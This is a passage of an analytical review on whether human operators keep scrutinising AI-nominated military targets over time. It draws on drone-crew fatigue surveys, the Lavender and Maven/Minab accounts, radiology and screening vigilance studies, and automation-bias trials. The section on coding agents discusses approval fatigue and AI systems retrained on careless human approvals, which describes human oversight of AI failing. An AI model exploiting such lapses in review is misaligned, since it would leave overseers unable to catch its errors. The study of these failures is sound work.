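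About 40% of the crew members rated their chance of dozing off at the controls during a dull period as moderate or high. Nearly half scored high enough on a standard sleepiness questionnaire for doctors and safety officers to worry about their job performance. Both figures are based on the crews' own estimates, and the question about dozing off at the controls was new and unvalidated.

Tvaryanas and colleagues also used a fatigue model to compare four schedules, and none did better than the one already in use. They concluded that the squadron had too few people. It had 6.8 crews for each ground control station, while Air Combat Command required 12.

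In this survey, each additional month of shift work was associated with about 8% higher odds of excessive sleepiness, which makes the effects of experience harder to study. If the increase compounds, a year of shift work multiplies the odds by about 2.5 (uncertainty range 1.2 to 5.3). An army that compared new operators with those who had used its targeting software for a year might therefore find that the experienced operators caught fewer errors and attribute this to growing trust in the software, when the cause was tiredness. The link between shift work and sleepiness is itself uncertain, because the survey compared different people at a single time rather than following the same people over time.

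Larger surveys describe the same working conditions:

- Thompson and Tvaryanas (2006), in *A Survey of Fatigue in Selected United States Air Force Shift Worker*, questioned 172 air force shift workers. Fatigue was greater in the drone squadron than in a squadron flying crewed radar aircraft, among maintenance staff as well as aircrew. The number of hours people said they slept did not predict how tired they felt.
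- Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a survey of more than 800 drone crew members between 2009 and 2011, in which 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress. Its main causes included long hours, frequent shift changes, too few staff and the strain of watching sensor feeds for hours on end.
- Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, in *Assessment of occupational burnout in United States Air Force Predator/Reaper “drone” operators*, measured exhaustion, cynicism and confidence in one's own work among 1,094 operators.
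- Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, assessed 72 Reaper crew members before, during and after missions. The unit worked 12-hour shifts, and its leaders often overruled limits on consecutive flying hours because they lacked staff. Scheiman and colleagues recommended going down to eight hours.

Scheiman and colleagues also cite earlier findings that 26% of active-duty drone personnel were emotionally exhausted, compared with 14% of those in the Air National Guard and reserves. How tiring this kind of work is can evidently depend on how a unit staffs it.

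These surveys show that crews were tired, but none of the crew studies measured catch rates by the hour or week. Questionnaire scores cannot replace that measurement because reported fatigue may not match performance. Van Dongen's volunteers felt only slightly sleepier as their lapses multiplied, while the Predator crews reported chronic fatigue but responded as fast as rested pilots at the start of their shifts.

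### Seconds per target in Gaza

The most specific claims about how operators behave when confirming targets in war come from Israel's campaign in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, for which he interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described Lavender as software that rated how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and said that at its peak it had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

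One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the main check was that the person was a man, since the army assumed that the armed groups had no women fighters.

The article traces this to a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that it was right about the person's affiliation in around 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence or the software's reasons for picking each person.

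The Israeli military disputes this. In a statement that the Guardian published, it said it did not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

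The two accounts are partly compatible, since a directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. They conflict over what the software was for and whether commanders dropped the requirement, and no published record settles either question. The Guardian's report on Lavender relied on the same six officers, whose accounts Abraham had shared with the paper, so it is not independent confirmation.

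Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, it doesn't show what share of the software's errors the officer caught. Checking whether the target is a man will catch nearly every woman the software has marked but almost no man it has marked wrongly. The figure also doesn't suggest that he was tired or had a long queue. At 20 seconds each, 50 targets take less than 17 minutes, so he could have spent longer on each unless other work filled his day. If his account is correct, the more likely explanation is that nobody expected him to look further.

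### Trust drift in an organisation

In the experiments described earlier, individuals came to trust an aid after watching it get many cases right. According to the officers, trust in Lavender grew across the army as a whole, because a small team gathered the evidence, commanders drew the conclusion and a rule then reduced checking for everybody. An officer who joined the unit the next day would have started out checking as little as an individual might otherwise do only after months.

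This kind of drift is also harder to undo. An operator who catches a serious error by an aid tends to check more carefully afterwards, as the students in the life-support experiment did. But an organisation that has relaxed its rules learns about errors only if somebody finds them, records them and reports them to a person who can change the rules, and officers who no longer look at the underlying intelligence will find few errors to report.

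The reported sample does not justify the decision either, because an error rate of 10% is a reason to check. The sample was large enough to measure that rate fairly well. If the team checked 300 people, the true rate probably lay between 7% and 14%, provided that the checkers were right. Under the rule worked out earlier, a check that stops 80% of false nominations and loses 15% of valid targets is worthwhile at a 10% error rate if a wrongful strike is at least 1.7 times as bad as a lost target. If the 10% held across all 37,000 names, some 3,700 people on the list had no such affiliation.

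A sample also goes out of date. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of targets depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that at times the definition included police and civil defence workers. Broadening the definition can raise the error rate, and a check made in the second week would not show a later increase.

Individual drift and a change of rules would look alike in a graph of catch rate by week, but an investigator with dated decisions from each operator could tell them apart. Individual drift should appear gradually and at a different time for each operator, depending on when they started, while a new rule should lower everyone's catch rate at once.

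### Maven in the Iran war

Published accounts of the Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran war describe its workings better than its results. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the system cuts planning from hours or days to minutes, and that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

How much human review a target gets seems to depend on its type. According to the former military leaders whom Albergotti interviewed, fixed sites come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. Human reviewers recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike to confirm that it is legitimate. AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. These cannot wait two days, so people probably have the least time to check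 the targets for which they rely most on AI.

It is not clear from these accounts how much time reviewers get. Albergotti says the technology allows more targeting than in earlier wars, at much higher speed, but he does not say how many nominations a reviewer handled or how long each one took. He describes a worry that reviewers may not keep up with the software, or may give in to pressure to approve targets without enough time to vet them. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told him there was a risk of relying too much on the machine and cutting human review short. These are warnings about what could happen, and neither man reports that it did. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress have asked the defence secretary how far the military used AI in its strikes.

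### The school in Minab

One strike in this war killed more than 150 people at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, which stood on a Revolutionary Guard compound. Critics blamed AI within days, but Albergotti's sources, most of them unnamed, blame human error. They say the officials who reviewed the satellite images missed subtle changes, including new walls and a separate entrance, and that analysts either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. An internet search would have found the school, and according to Reuters it appeared in Iranian business listings.

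If this is right, the false nomination came from a human-made list and human reviewers approved it. The case is still relevant to machine nomination. A list that lawyers and analysts have maintained for decades is usually right, so reviewers may come to check it as lightly as they would check reliable software. Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information and no older image to compare had little reason to doubt that the area was a military site. Even a rested and suspicious reviewer would probably have approved the nomination unless the procedure had put both images on the screen.

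Several things remain unestablished:

- Whether reviewers asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Military experts told Albergotti that this would have been normal if they had noticed anything odd, but that it was unclear whether anyone had asked.
- Whether Maven displayed, ranked or recommended the compound, and whether a language model summarised any of the documents about it.
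- Whether the pace of the campaign shortened the final review.

Much of the account also describes usual practice. People who know how the process normally works say the compound "would have been" on the list and reviewers "would have" looked at it, but they may not know what happened to this target. Albergotti also claims that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. That is plausible for software told to compare two images of the same building, but he cites no test of it, and according to his sources, people would first have had to flag the target.

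### What accounts from combat cannot show

The Lavender and Minab cases show that a military approval process can let weak checks through, but not how often this happens. Officers who found the review adequate have less reason to talk to journalists, and false nominations that operators stopped seldom make the news.

Official records also have gaps. Thompson and Tvaryanas cite an air force inspection that interviewed 8,339 shift workers. Of these, 12% had been through a harmful incident linked to fatigue, but only 31% of that group had reported it.

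Suppose that one unit lets 10 of 50 false nominations through and another lets 20 through, like the early and late operators in the first worked example. If one wrongful approval in ten becomes public, the careful unit will average one public case and the careless unit two. But about two times in five, the careful unit will by chance have at least as many public cases as the careless one.

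## Long-run evidence from medicine, baggage screening, driving and software

No army has published catch rates by the hour or the month. Hospitals come closer, because they record what a specialist decides about each image and often find out later whether the decision was right. Even so, few researchers have examined whether scrutiny declines on the job. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but only four from real workplaces. Two of the four concern radar. They are the wartime report on British aircrews, whose detection fell after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft, and the NORAD study, which had 16 operators. The other two cover airport X-ray screeners and Norwegian radiologists.

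### Breast screening in England

In England, two specialists separately examine each woman's screening mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. About one woman in a hundred has cancer. As in target confirmation, a trained person judges one still image after another and has to notice a rare exception. A cancer corresponds to a false nomination, the share of cancers a reader flags to the catch rate, and recalls of healthy women to false rejections. The readers searched the images without a machine aid, so the results are relevant to the effects of time on task but not to those of trust in an aid.

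Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, ran a year-long randomised trial with 360 readers at 46 centres, covering 1.19 million women. They expected the two readers of a batch to tire at the same point and so miss the same cancers. Batches typically held about 35 women, and in half of them the second reader worked in the opposite order to the first. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. Older records had suggested that opposite orders would detect one more cancer per 2,000 women, but the top of the trial's confidence interval was one per 2,500.

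Individual readers' odds of detecting a cancer were also practically the same at the 40th woman in a batch as at the first, while their recall rate dropped from 6.4% to 4.6%.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial could have missed a later decline. For the 2024 analysis, the researchers joined batches that a reader had examined without a break of 20 minutes or more. This gave sessions of up to 200 women, or about two hours at the median pace of 36 seconds each. They also counted the cancers that came to light within three years of screening. Over a session of 200 women:

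- The share of cancers that readers flagged showed no significant change. Doctors call this share sensitivity, which is not the same thing as d′.
- The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%.
- The average time per woman fell from 73.7 seconds to 55.1.

In signal detection terms, readers' ability to discriminate (d′) held steady while their threshold for recalling a woman (the criterion) rose. When two readers in the trial read the same batch in opposite orders, both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases late in the session do not explain the pattern.

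Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that these experts show no significant vigilance decrement, but the data are also consistent with a modest one. In their model, the odds of detecting a cancer change by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra women, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 women, the odds fall by about 8%, with an interval from a 21% loss to a 3% gain.

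Readers could also decide when to stop. The researchers compared sessions of similar length, which shows that the pattern does not come from fast readers working longer. But the comparison does not account for readers who stopped early on days when their attention was slipping. The late positions would then come mostly from days when they felt well. An operator on a fixed watch cannot leave early, so their late hours would include the bad days.

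### A small loss in Norway

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists between 2012 and 2018. Two radiologists score each woman's mammograms from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either sends the case to a joint discussion. Median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th image of a batch to 23 at the 150th. The table shows the researchers' modelled rates and the d′ and c calculated from them.

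| Position in the batch | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 0.46 |

The radiologists' ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue barely changed, but they became steadily more reluctant to flag anything. Broadbent and Gregory reported the same pattern in the laboratory in the 1960s. The loss looks larger when counted in misses, which rose by about a quarter, from 11.4% of cancers at the 10th image to 14.1% at the 150th.

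The true loss may be even larger, because Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it. Cancers that both overlooked are therefore absent from the data. Both radiologists normally read a batch in the same order, so if both grow stricter about what they flag, they should overlook more of the same cancers towards the end.

The fall is steeper in the raw records, from 93.2% of cancers flagged in the first three positions to 83.7% beyond the 66th. Part of this fall is unrelated to attention. Radiographers or the first reader sometimes warn the next reader about a suspicious case. Backmann and colleagues left the first three positions out of their model because they suspect that readers look at those cases first.

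The Norwegian result is close to the English result of Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, although they treat the two as partly in conflict. In Norway, the number of cancers found per 1,000 readings fell from 4.0 at the 10th image to 3.6 at the 200th, a loss of 10%. The English estimate over about the same range is 8%. There were enough Norwegian data to establish a loss of that size, but the English estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

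The Norwegian loss is small partly because the radiologists start out very ready to flag. A flag leads to a conversation between colleagues, so they can raise almost anything odd. About 1 reading in 200 involves a cancer. At the 10th image, they behave as if missing a cancer were about 110 times as bad as flagging a healthy woman. At the 150th image the ratio is about 80. The same calculation gave the early-watch operator a ratio of 12. An operator whose rejection may lose a target starts with a higher threshold, and the same change lowers the catch rate more. If c rises by 0.12, as it did for the radiologists between those two images, the early-watch operator's catch rate drops from 80% to about 76%.

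Breaks partly undo the change in criterion. English readers began a day with a recall rate of about 5%, which fell to 3.5% by the 200th woman. After a break of 20 minutes or more, it was back up to 4.7%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues see this as a drawback, because most of the extra recalls are false alarms, and they recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish. A commander who thinks wrongful strikes are much worse than lost targets might welcome an operator who returns from a break more suspicious of nominations.

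### The last hours of a radiology shift

Neither mammography study measured hours awake or hours on shift. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes two studies of long shifts. Ruutiainen and colleagues compared the preliminary and final reports on 8,062 images read by ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies, which could have affected a patient, appeared in 2% of the reports from the last two hours of a shift and 1% of the earlier ones. Hanna and colleagues examined 2.9 million examinations from many specialties and found more major discrepancies on longer shifts, on busier shifts and later in a shift.

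These studies show that mistakes grow more common late in a shift, but a discrepancy can be a miss or a false alarm, so they do not give a catch rate. Changes in the mix of patients and in time pressure over the day could also contribute to the increase. Still, the trainees' error rate doubled, which fits the military fatigue studies and suggests that stable detection over two hours is weak evidence about detection in the eleventh hour of a shift.

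### Airport X-ray screening

Airport screeners search a stream of images for rare threats, and European rules require a break, usually after 20 to 30 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise a field study that tested this limit with 22 screeners at an international airport. One group worked the usual 20 minutes, while the other could work for up to an hour and take a break whenever they chose. Both groups detected the same share of the weapon and explosive images that software inserted among the real bags, a routine practice at airports.

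Screeners' performance fell over time when bags came through at a high rate, but not at low or medium rates. This supports the laboratory finding that performance declines more when events come quickly. The screeners who chose their own stopping time also said they felt more engaged.

The method resembles the planted false nominations that an army could use. But a sample of 22 people can reveal only large differences in how rates change over time, and simulated threats may be easier to spot than the real ones that smugglers hide. Screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives in an undercover US operation that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite.

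### Endoscopists when the AI is switched off

Unlike workers in the jobs discussed so far, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera (colonoscopy) have an aid that could change how they work. Software marks suspected polyps on the screen, and the doctor judges each one, much as a confirming operator judges a marked vehicle. This raises the question of whether months of working this way make doctors worse at finding polyps without the software.

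Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software in late 2021. The date of each examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

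The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average, so inexperience does not explain the fall in detection, which occurred only when they worked without the software. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that the software raises detection by about eight percentage points while it is on.

Two findings in the same study weaken the explanation that the doctors had lost skill. First, the centres did many more colonoscopies after AI was introduced. The study includes 795 from before and 1,382 from after, counting those with AI, even though it leaves out each centre's first 100 with the software. Doctors may have looked less carefully simply because they were busier. Second, they found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate in both periods, roughly 0.06 per examination, so whatever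 they missed was mostly less serious. When the study appeared, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, urged caution about blaming AI alone, as Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) reports. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* adds seasonal variation and a changing mix of patients to the possible causes.

A later trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

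| Group | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved with the software. When they later worked without it, their results were neither better nor worse than at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors did not improve with the software, and their results did not get worse when it was removed.

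The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Among the experienced doctors in Pedersen's Norwegian trial, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Budzyń's figure is 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so a drop in the odds of around 15 to 20% fits both. Pedersen's measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, so if Budzyń's doctors were mainly missing tiny growths, Pedersen's trial would not have shown the same effect. Pedersen's doctors also knew that researchers were following their results, while Budzyń's team analysed old records.

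There is a hint of the opposite effect in trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had trained with the software later had better results than those who had trained without it, but they studied only six people.

Operators at a targeting console who lost their unaided skill would be slower to find targets that the software missed or to take over if it failed. They might also get worse at recognising false nominations, since rejecting a box around a truck takes the same knowledge of what a launcher looks like as finding the launcher unaided. The evidence for this second effect is indirect, because none of these studies measured how many wrong boxes the doctors rejected.

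### Watching an automated car

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a simulator experiment on a task that works much like the veto rule. Participants watched the road for hazards from a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, which suggests that their performance didn't decline because they had nothing to do.

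This is the clearest decline among the civilian jobs, but it comes from the least realistic setting. The volunteers took a short drive in a simulator, where nobody could really crash, so Hancock's objection to laboratory watches applies in full. As in a busy targeting queue, though, the drivers didn't control when each hazard appeared, and nobody else was watching for hazards they missed.

### Reviewing the work of software agents

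People who use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing and testing code, now make decisions similar to those of an operator who confirms targets. The agent proposes a result or asks permission for a step, and the person accepts or refuses.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct. In others it contained a defect that either made the automatic checks fail or went undetected by them. Participants readily spotted the defects that made the checks fail but often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident, so confidence is a poor measure of scrutiny. The researchers tracked gaze, clicks and heart rate and found that people did check, but they used generic tests that could not reveal the defect or misread the evidence in front of them,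 as some students in the life-support experiment did.

Twelve other regular AI users told the same researchers how their checking had changed. One checked the system's work at first but stopped after deciding that it did a good job. Another started verifying things again after being misled by a reference to an article that did not exist. Their accounts are consistent with trust drift in both directions, but they are recollections, and it was unclear how long the renewed scrutiny lasted.

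Programmers can rerun code later, and users eventually complain about defects, but operators seldom hear how a strike turned out. A wrongful approval is therefore more like a software defect that goes unnoticed than one that causes a visible failure.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on this and earlier research in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* to argue that users who face repeated permission requests stop reading what they approve (approval fatigue) and over time lose the skills they would need to judge the work. It is a position paper with no new data. Its most useful point for targeting is that careless approvals can teach an AI system that its mistakes were correct, because developers often train systems on people's responses. If a military retrained its targeting software on operators' decisions, each false nomination that an operator approved would become an example of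 a valid target.

### Which working conditions go with steady detection

Expertise alone does not protect performance. The Polish endoscopists had decades of practice, the Norwegian radiologists were specialists, and professional airport screeners still performed worse when bags came quickly. Expertise probably does help when people speed up. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that expert readers take in the gist of a mammogram at a glance, so they lose little by reading faster. Many operators who confirm targets will lack this fluency, because the number of Maven users is growing fast and nobody certifies them on thousands of cases a year, as England does with its mammogram readers.

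The evidence most consistently supports control of pace as a factor in whether detection holds up. The English readers could spend as long as they liked on each case, within a daily workload, and their detection stayed roughly steady. The airport screeners' performance declined only under a high load. The volunteers in the simulated car could not control the pace, and their detection fell. In combat, reviewers can take their time over a building, but a moving target may be gone before they finish.

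Time per case is only a partial measure of scrutiny. A Norwegian radiologist spends 23 to 35 seconds on a woman's mammograms, not much more than the 20 seconds an Israeli officer spent on a target nominated by Lavender. But the radiologist has all the necessary images on the screen and has learned what a cancer looks like from many confirmed cases, while the Israeli officers described checking little beyond the target's sex.

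English readers also get regular feedback on their accuracy. Each reads at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, takes part in the clinics that examine recalled women, compares their results with colleagues' and sits an annual test. At the trial's median of 5,640 cases and a cancer rate of 0.88%, a reader sees about 50 cancers a year. Centres also hold monthly reviews of cancers diagnosed between screenings. Few operators who confirm machine-nominated targets get comparable feedback. The life-support and coding experiments suggest that people keep checking when errors are visible, so feedback may be the largest difference between a reading room and a targeting cell.

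People who read medical scans can take breaks when they need them. The airport study found no harm in letting screeners choose when to take breaks, and a break restores some of their suspicion. Drone crews work fixed shifts, often short of staff, and usually can't hand over in the middle of a strike.

A second reader is the condition that combat could copy most easily. Two radiologists read each of about 7,100 cancers in Norway, and in roughly a quarter of cases only one of the two flagged the cancer. A single reader would have missed about one in eight. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined a year of routine English data on 805,206 women. According to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), a second reader increased the number of cancers found and reduced the number of women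 recalled for tests. Recalls can fall because in England a third reader or a group settles any disagreement.

Radiologists in Norway must discuss a case if one of them has doubts about it. A targeting cell could likewise let either of two analysts send a nomination back.

Review by two analysts would work best if neither saw the other's verdict, though the English trial gives little sign that this matters much. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, yet the 16 centres that hid it found cancer at the same rate as the trial as a whole. Those readers were told to judge independently, and the women had a right to a separate opinion. A commander who receives an approved target package may be in a different position, since it often arrives because it has been approved. A second analyst would not have helped at Minab if, as Albergotti's sources say,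 the reviewers all worked from the same outdated information.

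## Short trials with fresh operators and how they differ from combat use

Most of the civilian evidence comes from people doing their normal jobs, but research on how people judge military AI advice relies mainly on short trials in which participants briefly use an aid they have never used before. Two trials published in 2026 found that military personnel followed AI advice less readily than critics of the technology feared. Neither could show whether this would last through a shift or a campaign.

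### Friend or enemy aircraft

The first trial took its method from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the survey, in which participants identified aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They learned to tell the two apart by the wings and tail, practised on five aircraft with feedback, and then judged ten more, with 10 seconds for an easier aircraft and 7 for a harder one. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still in testing. About half of the recommendations were wrong.

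Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the rate was about 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. These figures compare different people by their general familiarity with AI, such as whether they could program, so they don't show how one person's trust changes over time. No participant used the aid for more than ten rounds.

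Many participants could hardly do the task. On average they got 2.65 out of 5 practice aircraft right, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. A person who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so switching answers is weak evidence of over-reliance.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to the 236 West Point cadets, who took a median of 12 minutes. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under with some university education. They measured how often people abandoned their own answer for a wrong one the AI recommended, counting only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. After adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other factors, they found a rate of 8.3% for the cadets (confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

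These figures do not translate directly into catch rates, because they don't count people as following bad advice if their first answer was already wrong and the AI confirmed it. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right. If they did equally well in the test, about 23% of their first answers already matched the wrong recommendation, and another 8% or so switched to it. That implies a catch rate of about 69%, not the 92% that the switching rate alone would suggest. The public got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, so their catch rate was probably much lower.

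Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably includes many cases in which cadets agreed with the AI. The analysis covers 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds in which the 236 cadets should have received AI advice. But half of the recommendations were wrong, so the AI should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about 260 rounds. In the rest, the cadet had no reason to switch.

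Comparing the groups is still useful. Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by arguing that people who identify aircraft for a living should perform no differently. The cadets did perform differently, although Horowitz told a reporter that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026)). Some of the gap may also come from the three years between the surveys, when chatbots became familiar.

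### Strike approvals by Israeli personnel

In the second trial, which dealt with strikes, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, which they report in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They planned an experimental survey in which participants assessed intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts, as they describe in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

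In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) summarises a study he conducted with colleagues. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

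This is evidence that operators do not defer to a machine just because it is a machine. It is much weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because the main result compares approval rates for two sources of information. Suppose a group approves 95% of the strikes that human officers propose and 90% of those that the AI proposes. The group shows algorithm aversion, but if it chose its rejections at random, it would still approve about 90% of the AI's false nominations.

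The effect of extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluations of the AI's advice. But if explanations make people as willing to approve the AI's targets as a human officer's, they could raise approvals of good and bad nominations alike. Only cases with a known right answer can show whether people judged the nominations better or just approved more of them. The abstract also describes trust in military AI as "dynamic", meaning that it varies with the person, the stakes and the information on the screen.

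The result does not contradict the Israeli officers who described approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds. They said the army had already decided that they need not examine the underlying intelligence. Kahn and colleagues similarly say of their own findings that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the procedures cause the harm, even when no individual is biased towards machines.

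### Labels on a gunner's screen

In an Australian experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested what people do when they can see the evidence for themselves. As reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, they showed 81 trainee officers 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. Each participant played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission and had to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. A person appeared in each clip, carrying a weapon in some and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had correct labels in the style of AI software, some had incorrect labels, and some had none.

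The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied on their own eyes.

In one series, trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera instead of a rifle. If the published model is an ordinary logistic one, its coefficients imply that, at the higher video resolution, they chose correctly about 93% of the time with a rifle and about 29% with a camera. Correct labels from the aid should have been most useful in the camera cases. The trainees made their decisions independently of the aid, as advocates of human control would wish, and still appear to have shot many people who posed no threat.

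The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. For the best-measured comparisons, the uncertainty is wide enough that correct labels might have raised a 50% chance of a right decision to 60%.

### Could these designs have shown change over time?

At West Point, the easier aircraft always came first, so either the passage of time or the harder images could explain a difference between early and late rounds. The analysis of wrong advice covers only the first five rounds, or at most 50 seconds of viewing.

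A better order of rounds would not have solved the problem, because the cadet study had too few cases. Each cadet received wrong AI advice in about one of the easier rounds, which gave about 260 cases. If the share who followed it had doubled from 5% in the first half of those cases to 10% in the second, a standard test would have missed the change about two times in three. The survey of 9,000 had plenty of cases, with about 20,000 wrong AI recommendations, but it used the same fixed order and also took only minutes.

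The Australian trainees watched about four minutes of footage. The Israeli result compares sources of information and doesn't show whether scrutiny changes between the first hour and the tenth. So the reassuring findings from 2026 are compatible with no decline in scrutiny over a long shift, a steep decline or an improvement.

### Twenty people doing the work of 2,000

Supporters of AI targeting often cite a demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which helped to develop Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that in 2022 a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues describe the gain as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold difference is in staff.

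The demonstration compared the size of two teams that did a similar amount of work. It did not measure how many false nominations either team let through, or whether the team of 20 would perform as well after a week of night shifts. The 2003 team also worked in a real war, while the corps developed its methods in exercises.

With fewer staff, there is less time to examine each target. At the pace that army leaders hope for, a team of 20 has 72 seconds of staff time per decision, while a team of 2,000 would have two hours. Some of the people in 2003 would have handled the same evidence and might have noticed that it was wrong, although most were not there to catch errors and software now does much of their searching and copying.

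### Conditions that raise the catch rate in a short trial

Participants in a trial usually know, or can guess, that some of the advice is wrong. Dobos and colleagues told their participants that the labels could be inaccurate, and suggest that this may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. The West Point experiment offers more direct evidence because it randomly varied what cadets read about the adviser. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Combat operators use software that their own army has tested and approved, so they should be more inclined to follow it than people who have just read a warning.

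Warnings alone have a limited effect, however, since many students in the life-support experiments accepted a wrong diagnosis despite being warned. A warning may work better when a person can check a picture than when they have to open and compare several readings. If so, a warning would protect an operator who has to combine radar, signals intelligence and imagery less than the aircraft and video tasks suggest.

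Errors are also far more common in the aircraft task than in software that armies would consider fielding, which keeps participants suspicious.

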